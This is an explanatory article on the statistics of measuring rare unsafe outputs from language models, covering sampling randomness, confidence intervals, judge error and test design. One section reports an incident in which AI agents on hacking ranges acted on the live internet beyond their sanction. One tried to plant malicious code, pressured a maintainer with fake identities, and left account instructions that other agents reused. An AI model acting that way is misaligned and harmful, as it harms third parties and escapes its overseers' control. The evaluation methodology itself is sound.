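# Sampling randomness and inference nondeterminism in measuring rare unsafe behaviour of language models

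## How a language model's randomness enters a measured rate

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and in ordinary use it picks at random from the likely continuations. Developers and outside researchers test these models for unsafe behaviour, from giving usable instructions for a crime to flattering a user's false belief. They usually send the model a list of requests and report the share of replies that were harmful. But the same request can get a refusal the first time and a full answer the second. The reported share is therefore an estimate of a probability, and its quality depends on what made the replies vary.

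A prompt is the text that a user or tester sends to the model, and a sample is one complete output for one prompt. A judge decides whether each sample shows the unsafe behaviour. The judge can be a person or a fixed rule, but is most often a second language model. A sample counts as a hit if the judge decides that it shows the behaviour.

### From token scores to a finished output

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the opening "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9,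 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The program then has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the one with the highest score, here "all". Random sampling picks tokens according to their probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time and "the" 33%. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a special end token or hits a length limit. Two settings control the sampling. The temperature divides the scores before softmax, so low values favour the most likely token and high values make the probabilities more even. Testers usually write greedy decoding as temperature 0. The seed starts the random-number generator, and reusing it should in principle reproduce the same draws.

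Every token becomes part of the context for the next one, so an early draw can determine the rest of the reply. Suppose the first word begins a refusal with probability 0.97 and a compliant answer with probability 0.03, and the rest of the reply follows from that opening. Greedy decoding produces a refusal every time, so its output would never reveal the compliant answers that random sampling produces about 3% of the time.

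Real models show the same gap. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's safety training). With one greedy sample per prompt, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 samples per prompt at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, another small open model, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The larger figures count a prompt once whether it produced one harmful answer or 9,000, so they aren't rates of harmful output. They do show that a model can refuse a prompt under greedy decoding and still have a chance well above zero of complying when sampled.

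### The per-prompt probability and the behaviour rate

Fix the model, the decoding settings and the judge, and take one prompt $x$. One sample $y$ for that prompt then has a definite chance of being a hit, which is the per-prompt probability:

$$p(x) = \Pr[\text{the judge labels } y \text{ a hit}]$$

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call $p(x)$ the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query risk. A single sample gives only a yes or a no, whereas $p(x)$ can take any value between 0 and 1, including values like $10^{-7}$ that are too small to distinguish from zero with a few samples.

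The behaviour rate is the average of $p(x)$ over prompts drawn from some distribution $D$:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\,p(x)\,]$$

To estimate the behaviour rate $r$, a tester draws prompts from $D$, takes one or more samples for each, and divides the number of hits by the number of samples. Because $r$ is an average, it doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. Suppose there are two sets of 1,000 prompts. In the first, $p(x) = 0.01$ for every prompt. In the second, ten prompts always produce a hit and the other 990 never do. The behaviour rate is 1% in both, but a user who keeps retrying will eventually get a harmful answer to any prompt in the first set and to only ten in the second.

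A model's rate of harmful output depends on the prompts, the decoding settings and the judge, so it is meaningful only when all three are specified. Even the wording of a prompt can change the rate. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of their requests 25 times each while keeping the meaning, and then estimated $p(x)$ for every version. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about $9 \times 10^{-7}$ with the original wording to 0.19 with the rewording that had the highest estimate, a factor of roughly 200,000. Most shifts were smaller, but the measured rate can still vary greatly with which phrasing a test set happens to contain.

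Testers cannot always choose the decoding settings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists a default temperature of 1.0 in its API documentation, so a tester who leaves the field blank measures the rate at that value. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the caller sends. The tester therefore measures that model's rate at whatever setting the developer uses.

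The measured rate can also depend on the judge and on what counts as a hit. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and judge models sorted the replies into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same 35,005 replies from two of the tested models. By Larsen's counts, full compliance was 5.6% under the Llama judge and 8.3% under the Claude judge. Counting partial compliance as a hit too raises these rates to 13.0% and 19.6%, so the measured rate for the same replies varies by a factor of more than three. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the labels, but most of that agreement was on plain refusals.

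### Four sources of variation

Repeating a safety test can give a somewhat different rate. The difference may come from the prompts the tester drew, the tokens the model sampled, how the hardware carried out the arithmetic, or the judge's decisions.

For the first two, a standard identity separates the contributions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of a test score into data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, which comes from the model giving different answers to one question. For a single sample of a randomly drawn prompt, scored 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, the split is

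$$r(1-r) = \mathrm{Var}_x[\,p(x)\,] + \mathbb{E}_x[\,p(x)(1-p(x))\,].$$

In the set of 1,000 prompts above where every prompt has $p(x) = 0.01$, the first term is zero and all the variation comes from token draws. In the set where ten prompts always produce a hit and the rest never do, the second term is zero, and asking the same prompt again gives no new information. More samples per prompt shrink only the second term, so reducing the first requires more prompts. Wang found that prediction variance was usually the larger part when comparing pairs of models on the same questions, but those were mostly tests of ability such as mathematics and coding, and the balance may differ for refusals.

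Refusals vary between runs. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of Larsen's prompts changed label at least once over the 20 runs. One request for harmful instructions drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones, so a tester who asked once could have recorded any of the three outcomes. The same problem exists outside safety. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, a 2026 paper, attributes 10–34% of the variance in outputs to variation within one model, enough for a tester with one sample per prompt to mistake random variation for the effect of a better prompt.

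Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness, but a served model's replies can still vary because rounding can differ with the order of operations and with the other requests that the hardware processes in the same batch. Jurafsky and Martin's description of greedy decoding as fully deterministic for a given model and context therefore holds in theory but not for served models. When Larsen ran each prompt five times with greedy decoding, the five replies matched byte for byte on 73.4% of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and on only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Anthropic's documentation warns that results "will not be fully deterministic" at temperature 0. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also found variance between runs at temperature 0 on reasoning tasks, but did not determine whether it came from batching, other infrastructure effects or randomness in the reasoning strategies themselves.

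For Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy reply had the same label as the majority of the five in 98.7% of cases, so most of the differences in text did not affect the measurement.

The judge adds variation in two ways. First, it can give identical replies different labels. Among the prompts for which Larsen had five identical greedy replies, the Claude judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. The judge ran at temperature 1.0, so some of this inconsistency is probably due to its own sampling randomness. Second, one judge can be consistently stricter than another.

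The second kind can account for most of the variance in a safety score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models rate 141 replies to 36 prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences between judges, including their disagreements over particular replies and over the wording of their instructions, made up 73% of the variance. Repeated calls to the judges added less than 0.5% to the variance of the average score. The tested models' replies stayed fixed across these calls, so the small figure does not measure how much a model's own answers vary.

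Judge errors also matter more when the behaviour is rarer. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000, the error barely changes a measured rate of 5%. But in a test that draws 10,000 samples per prompt and checks for any hit, it would produce a false hit on about 63% of perfectly safe prompts. Angell and colleagues list judge error among the limitations of their method, and it could affect their headline percentages. The judge's error rate on Olmo-3-7B was almost certainly lower than one in 10,000, because 82% of prompts produced no hits in 10,000 samples. Other models may phrase refusals in ways that the judge wrongly flags more often.

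Taking more samples per prompt averages out the randomness of the token draws and any rounding differences that change from one call to the next. It also averages out the judge's inconsistency with itself, provided each sample gets a fresh label. It does not remove rounding effects that repeat identically on every call, the effect of which prompts the tester happened to pick, or a consistent bias in the judge. If the judge is too lenient, for example, a large number of samples will give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

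### A probability of one in a million

Small rates matter because deployed models answer so many prompts. Suppose the behaviour rate is one in a million and users send a million prompts, each drawn independently from the same distribution and sampled once. The expected number of hits is

$$n r = 10^6 \times 10^{-6} = 1.$$

The chance of at least one hit is a different quantity:

$$1 - (1 - r)^n = 1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63.$$

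If a million prompts arrive every day, about 37% of days have no hits, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. The average is one hit a day, but the chance of at least one hit on a given day is only about 63%. Angell and colleagues conflate these two quantities in a footnote, where they set the chance of at least one hit approximately equal to $nr$, the expected number of hits, and arrive at 1. The approximation works only while $nr$ is far below one. With 10,000 prompts, both quantities are about 0.01, but with five million, the expected number is 5 and the chance is 99.3%.

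The calculation doesn't require every prompt to be equally risky, because each fresh draw from the distribution has probability $r$ of producing a hit however much $p(x)$ varies between prompts. It does require independent draws. If thousands of users copy the same prompt from one another, the expected number of hits stays the same, but the hits cluster and the chance of seeing none goes up.

Language models now receive billions of prompts a day, according to both Angell and colleagues and Jones and colleagues. If one response in a million is unsafe, every billion prompts produce about a thousand unsafe responses. Jones and colleagues report that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts. At the same rate, a test that samples one response to each of 1,000 prompts would find no unsafe responses 99.9% of the time.

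## What a count of harmful outputs can show

A clean test, meaning one with no hits, still rules out rates above a certain level, and elementary statistics gives that level. Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent samples, each with the same probability $p$ of being a hit, and the judge makes no mistakes. The number of hits $X$ then follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr[X = k] = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

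$p$ is the per-prompt probability if the tester samples one prompt repeatedly, and the behaviour rate if each sample uses a freshly drawn prompt. If the tester instead takes many samples from each of a few prompts, the statistical model does not hold for the behaviour rate, because hits cluster on the riskier prompts and the count carries less information than its size suggests.

### No hits

The chance of a clean test is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

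$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true rate were above this bound, fewer than one test in twenty would produce no harmful outputs. Since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ when $p$ is small, the bound is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Medicine has long used this rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero or who have not yet had a serious complication themselves. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact version, which works for any confidence level. At 99% confidence the bound is about $4.6/n$.

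| Samples, all without a hit | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% |

A 95% chance of at least one harmful output requires $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ samples.

| True rate | Samples for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Carter and Woolson suggest using this formula to plan a study by choosing the rate to rule out and collecting enough cases to do so if no events occur. A good model can easily fail such a test. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's rate is below 0.1% and draws 2,995 samples, none of which may be harmful. A model with a true rate of 0.05% passes only 22% of the time. Even at 0.01%, a tenth of the permitted rate, it passes only 74% of the time. A plan that allows one harmful output needs about 4,740 samples, because the bound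 is then roughly $4.7/n$. The developer has to choose that plan in advance, because adding samples after a harmful output until the bound is low enough means that the confidence level is no longer 95%.

### Intervals for a small number of hits

Once there are hits, the tester usually wants a lower bound as well. The textbook 95% interval, often called the Wald interval, takes the observed rate $\hat p = X/n$ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

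$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The textbook formula for a confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal distribution. The formula works well for moderate rates. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, 27.3% of 876 prompts changed label at least once. Larsen used a better method to calculate an interval of 24.4% to 30.3%, and the textbook formula gives the same interval to within about 0.1 percentage points.

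The normal-approximation interval fails completely when a test finds no harmful outputs. The observed rate is 0, so the estimated standard error is also 0 and the interval has no width. A tester who reported this interval would be claiming to know that the model never misbehaves. The bootstrap, a common alternative, fails for a similar reason. It creates new datasets by redrawing from the observed labels with replacement, then measures how much the rate varies between them. If every observed label is "safe", every label in the new datasets is too, so the interval again has zero width.

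Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations with known true rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the truth. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower for smaller tests. They advise against the method when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. That threshold is too low for rare behaviour, because their true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and near zero the interval's reliability depends on the expected number of harmful outputs. With a true rate of 0.1% and 1,000 samples, 37% of tests have no harmful outputs and produce a zero-width interval, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

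The Clopper-Pearson interval, one of two older intervals that perform much better, comes directly from the binomial distribution. For $k$ hits, its lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more hits would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which $k$ or fewer hits would have that probability. By construction, it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it tends to be wider than necessary.

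The Wilson interval keeps every candidate rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of $\hat p$, but calculates the standard error from $p$ instead of from $\hat p$. With $z = 1.96$, this gives

$$\frac{n\hat p + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2/4}.$$

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) explains the interval's midpoint as the rate the tester would get after adding about four imaginary observations, half of them hits. With zero hits, the interval runs from 0 to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, or about $3.8/n$.

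| Method (two-sided, 95%) | 0 hits in 1,000 | 10 hits in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 0.038% to 0.162% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.383% | 0.054% to 0.184% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 0.368% | 0.048% to 0.184% |

In a footnote, Angell and colleagues give the Clopper-Pearson interval for the ten-hit case to warn that their brute-force estimates are unreliable for low-probability prompts. They misprint the upper end as $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$, which is below their lower end of $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$. It should be $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$. The warning is right, because even after 10,000 samples the upper end is nearly four times the lower end.

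The upper ends for zero hits are larger than the 0.299% from the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, whereas the rule of three puts the whole 5% on the upper side. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in model output, reports a failure rate of 0.0% for one type of prompt, with a Wilson interval of 0.0% to 2.1%, as expected for zero failures in its set of 180 prompts. The one-sided bound for the same data is 1.65%. Both are legitimate, but a reader comparing two safety reports needs to know which one each report used.

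The Clopper-Pearson interval is a safer choice than the Wilson interval when a claim about rare behaviour depends on the lower end. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because Clopper-Pearson is needlessly wide, but Wilson can miss the true rate too often when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.017% and a tester draws 1,000 samples. About 16% of such tests have at least one hit, and a single hit is enough to raise the lower end of the Wilson interval to 0.018%, just above the true rate. The Wilson interval therefore contains the true rate only 84% of the time, while the Clopper-Pearson interval always does so at least 95% of the time.

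Anglin also proposes repairing the bootstrap by adding one or two imaginary hits and the same number of imaginary non-hits before redrawing. This removes the zero-width problem and is useful for measures with no simple formula. But Anglin's main simulations used at most 250 items and true proportions of 50% to 95%, which by symmetry also cover rates down to 5%. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about a rate of 0.1%.

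### How much a prior decides

A Bayesian tester begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it with the data. The convenient choice is a Beta distribution. A prior of $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$ acts like $a$ imaginary hits and $b$ imaginary non-hits, so after $k$ hits in $n$ samples the result is

$$p \mid k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k), \qquad \mathbb{E}[p \mid k] = \frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

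Here the Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a single rate, not how the risk differs between prompts. Bowyer and colleagues use $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, is $\mathrm{Beta}(0.5,0.5)$. A developer who already believes the rate is around one in 10,000 might use $\mathrm{Beta}(1, 9999)$.

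| Prior | Estimate, 0 in 1,000 | 95% upper bound, 0 in 1,000 | Estimate, 10 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.100% | 0.299% | 0.110% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.050% | 0.192% | 0.105% |
| Beta(1, 9999) | 0.009% | 0.027% | 0.055% |

The first two priors are both meant to be neutral, and with ten hits their estimates agree to within 5%. With no hits, one estimate is twice the other, because the estimate is then $a/(a+b+n)$ and its numerator comes entirely from the prior.

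The third prior is equivalent to 10,000 earlier samples. After a test of 1,000 samples with no harmful outputs, it gives an upper bound eleven times lower than the uniform prior does, and almost all of that confidence comes from the prior. This prior can be reasonable if the developer tested a nearly identical model 10,000 times, but it is hard to defend if further training has changed how the model refuses.

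Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, draw the opposite lesson from the disagreement between neutral priors. They argue that no prior is truly neutral, so analysts should put what they know into the prior and report the whole resulting distribution. They also warn that a deliberately pessimistic bound can mislead a later decision if someone treats it as a best estimate. This is a fair point for a decision-maker who trusts the analyst, but an outside reader of a developer's safety report may not share the developer's prior. That reader can at least check the zero-hit bound from $n$ alone.

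### Comparing two rates

Testers often care less about a rate than about a change in it, for example whether a new version of a model misbehaves more often than the last one. This is much more expensive than detecting a single hit. Suppose the tester wants an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a difference between true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The usual approximation for the samples needed per model is

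$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Detecting a difference between harmful-output rates of 1% and 2% takes about 2,300 samples per model, for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. By comparison, 299 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful output from a model with a 1% rate. With 1,000 samples per model, the test would detect the difference between 1% and 2% only about 45% of the time.

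Distinguishing a harmful-output rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 samples per model, and distinguishing 0.01% from 0.02% takes about 235,000. In each case, the tester gets roughly 23 harmful outputs from one model and 46 from the other. The raw counts are therefore a quick way to judge a claimed doubling. A rise from three harmful outputs to six is weak evidence, even if each model was sampled many thousands of times.

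The formula treats the two sets of samples as independent. If both models answer the same prompts and tend to produce harmful outputs on the same ones, comparing them prompt by prompt can reduce the number of samples required. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the two models' per-prompt probabilities of harmful output are correlated.

### False hits

The calculations so far assume a perfect judge. Two numbers describe an imperfect one. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the probability that it flags a truly unsafe output, and its specificity $q_0$ is the probability that it passes a safe one. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge flags a share

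$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Suppose 0.1% of outputs are unsafe, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. Out of 10,000 outputs, 10 are unsafe, and the judge flags 9 of them. It also wrongly flags about 50 of the 9,990 safe outputs. The total is about 59 flags, or 0.59% of outputs, which is nearly six times the true rate. Only about 15% of the flagged outputs are unsafe.

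*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates rates below $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$ and understates rates above it. For the judge in this example, which most people would call good, that threshold is 4.8%. The judge would seem slightly lenient on a benchmark where models misbehave a quarter of the time, but on a well-behaved model, most of the outputs it flagged would be false alarms.

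False hits also make comparisons harder because they add noise without adding any difference between the models. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% with this judge takes about 124,000 samples per model instead of 23,500.

The standard correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

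With the exact values, the formula gives the correct answer, $(0.005895 + 0.995 - 1)/0.895 = 0.001$. In practice the tester has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a calibration set, a collection of outputs with trusted human labels, and this makes the correction useless when the behaviour is rare.

Suppose people label 1,000 safe outputs and the tester counts how many the judge wrongly flags. The expected number is five, but the actual count will vary by chance. Even if the tester knows the sensitivity and the flagged rate exactly, a calibration set with three false flags gives a corrected rate of 0.32%, more than three times the true rate. With six false flags the corrected rate is −0.01%, and with eight it is −0.24%. About 38% of such calibrations will contain six or more false flags and therefore give a negative rate of harmful output.

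More samples from the tested model won't fix this. The approximate variance of the corrected rate, as Lee and colleagues give it, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2},$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of safe and unsafe outputs in the calibration set. When $\theta$ is tiny, the factor $\theta^2$ wipes out the sensitivity term and the specificity term remains at nearly full size. With 1,000 labelled safe outputs, the specificity term alone gives a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, two and a half times the rate the tester is trying to measure. Reducing that to a quarter of the true rate would take about 100,000 labelled safe outputs.

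Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval that includes the calibration uncertainty. For 59 flags in 10,000 outputs, with a calibration set that gave 5 false flags among 1,000 safe outputs and 90 correct flags among 100 unsafe ones, the interval runs from 0% to about 0.57%. It shows little more than that the true rate is probably below the raw flagged rate of 0.59%.

They also suggest allocating labels where they help most, starting with a pilot of about ten safe and ten unsafe outputs. For the judge in this example, the best split is roughly 235 safe outputs for every unsafe one, but the judge would make no errors on the pilot's ten safe outputs 95% of the time, so the pilot would usually not reveal this split.

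The correction can also go wrong when testers calibrate a judge on one model and reuse the result for another, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. In a test on biology questions, one judge was much better at grading Qwen 2.5 7B's answers than Gemma 3 12B's, and sharing the calibration produced a seemingly confident estimate of the difference between the two models with the wrong sign. Fiedler recommends checking $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, a summary of judge quality, before trusting a corrected estimate. This check is sensible for accuracy scores but isn't enough for rare behaviour. The judge above has a $J$ of 0.895, far better than any in Fiedler's biology test, and the correction still fails. A drop in specificity from 99.5% to 99.4% between two models would hardly change $J$, but it would add as many false hits as there are real unsafe outputs.

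Fiedler finds that a different estimator, PPI++, is more stable. It starts from the human-labelled rate on a random set of the tested model's own outputs, then uses the judge's labels on a larger set to reduce the noise. At a true rate of 0.1%, 1,000 such outputs contain about one unsafe example. For the judge in this example, the variance formula gives a reduction of only about 14% compared with using the human labels alone. PPI++ avoids the worst errors of the Rogan-Gladen correction mainly because it gives the judge's labels little weight.

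A judge with no recorded errors can still be wrong about most of the outputs it flags when harmful outputs are rare. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000 and a test with no false positives in 13,000 healthy people. Every positive result is real if the test's false-positive rate is zero, but only 4.9% are real if the rate is one in 13,000, which could easily have produced the same data.

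Resampling the calibration data does not solve that problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of items from different reviewers are similar. The judge's specificity on the calibration set was 91 out of 94, and the paper redraws this number from a binomial distribution 10,000 times to carry its uncertainty into the final interval. This is good practice when errors have occurred. But if the judge had scored 94 out of 94, every redraw would have returned a specificity of exactly 100%, so the interval for specificity would have had zero width, as in the bootstrap failure.

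### Checking every hit by hand

When a behaviour is rare, people can read everything the judge flags, which is much less work than calibrating the judge. In the running example, they would read 59 outputs instead of thousands. If the readers are right, they confirm 9 hits and discard 50. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 9 in 10,000 is 0.041% to 0.171%, far narrower than the 0% to 0.57% from the statistical correction. The same check is worthwhile when a tester counts labels that changed because of batching, since judge errors can look like real changes.

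The readers can make some mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 2% of the false flags, that adds about one false hit to the nine real ones. But the second check needs to make different mistakes from the first, and a second model may not. Larsen's two model judges agreed on most labels, but their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.62.

Re-checking hits cannot find the unsafe outputs that the judge passed. If the true rate is 0.1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity gives a confirmed rate of 0.09%, which is a small error. A judge with 30% sensitivity would give 0.03%, and the flagged outputs would not reveal the error. Missed outputs also affect the zero-hit bound: if the judge flags none of $n$ samples, the true rate is below about $3/(nq_1)$, where $q_1$ is the judge's sensitivity. A judge that catches half of the unsafe outputs therefore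 doubles the bound compared with a judge that catches all of them.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged outputs is unlikely to reveal unsafe ones when they are rare. In the example, one unsafe output is hidden among 9,941 unflagged ones, so a reader who checks 500 of them has a 5% chance of finding it. If the reader finds none, the rule of three shows only that the rate among unflagged outputs is below 0.6%, which is six times the overall true rate.

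Making the judge stricter is more efficient. The StrongREJECT judge that Angell and colleagues used gives scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted an output as harmful if it scored at least 0.75. Having people read every output that scored at least 0.25 would catch many of the borderline misses, but it would mean more reading and would still miss harmful outputs that the judge scores at 0. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection altogether.

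### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents, models that work through many steps on their own, on simulated networks for hacking exercises (cyber ranges). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

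Ten affected runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. It is hard to name a population that this interval describes, because the runs covered seven models on two ranges. AISI catalogued 19 separate actions. Of these, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten affected runs.

| Model | Affected runs | Rate | Wilson interval |
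|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The pooled figure of 8.2% mostly reflects how many of the 122 runs AISI assigned to Mythos 5. A test with twice the share of Mythos 5 runs would have produced a much higher figure from the same models.

Even within one model, the counts are not strictly binomial, because the runs were not independent. One Mythos agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity. The nine affected runs may therefore contain much less information than nine independent ones, and the interval of 11.4% to 35.2% is probably too narrow.

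The runs also differed in ways that could change the probability itself. In some, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going outside the intended scope, although AISI notes that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access, and it says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. It also halted the evaluation when it discovered the incident, so the number of runs depended partly on what the agents did, whereas the binomial model requires the tester to fix that number in advance.

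## More prompts or more samples per prompt

A tester who can collect 10,000 samples can send 10,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts 100 times each. Both designs estimate the same behaviour rate, but the second can be far less precise because all the samples from one prompt share that prompt's risk.

### The variance of an estimated rate

Suppose the tester draws $m$ prompts independently from the distribution $D$ and takes $k$ samples of each. Let $\hat p_i$ be the share of hits for prompt $i$, and let the estimate $\hat r$ be the average of these shares. For a fixed prompt, $\hat p_i$ has mean $p(x_i)$ and variance $p(x_i)(1-p(x_i))/k$. The choice of prompt adds the variance of $p$ itself, and averaging over $m$ prompts divides the total by $m$:

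$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{1}{m}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{k}\right]$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example of the diminishing returns from extra samples per prompt, in which a question's chance of being answered correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Compared with sampling one answer per question, sampling two cuts the variance by a third, sampling six cuts it by five-ninths, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds.

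If all $mk$ samples were independent, the variance would be $r(1-r)/(mk)$. The actual variance is larger by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

$$1 + (k-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{r(1-r)}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if every prompt has the same probability of a hit and 1 if every prompt either always or never produces one. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the number of independent samples that would be equally informative. For 10,000 samples from 100 prompts, that number is 917 if $\rho = 0.1$ and 198 if $\rho = 0.5$.

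When the behaviour is rare, $\rho$ is almost equal to the chance that a prompt that has produced a hit will produce another on a fresh sample. That chance is $s = \mathbb{E}[p^2]/r$, and $\rho = (s-r)/(1-r)$. A tester can therefore estimate $\rho$ with few extra samples by resampling the prompts that produced hits.

### Two models with the same rate

Two models can both have a behaviour rate of 0.1% but differ in how the behaviour is spread across prompts. In the uniform model, every prompt has a 0.1% probability of producing the behaviour. In the concentrated model, one prompt in 1,000 always produces it and the others never do.

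| Design | No hits, uniform | No hits, concentrated | Standard error, uniform | Standard error, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts × 100 samples | 0.005% | 90% | 0.03 points | 0.32 points |
| 1,000 prompts × 10 samples | 0.005% | 37% | 0.03 points | 0.10 points |
| 10,000 prompts × 1 sample | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.03 points | 0.03 points |

For the uniform model, the chance that a test finds no unsafe responses is $0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.005\%$ in every design. For the concentrated model, the chance depends only on the number of prompts, and with 100 prompts it is $0.999^{100} \approx 90\%$. In the other 10% of tests, at least one dangerous prompt turns up and the measured rate is 1% or more, at least ten times the true rate of 0.1%.

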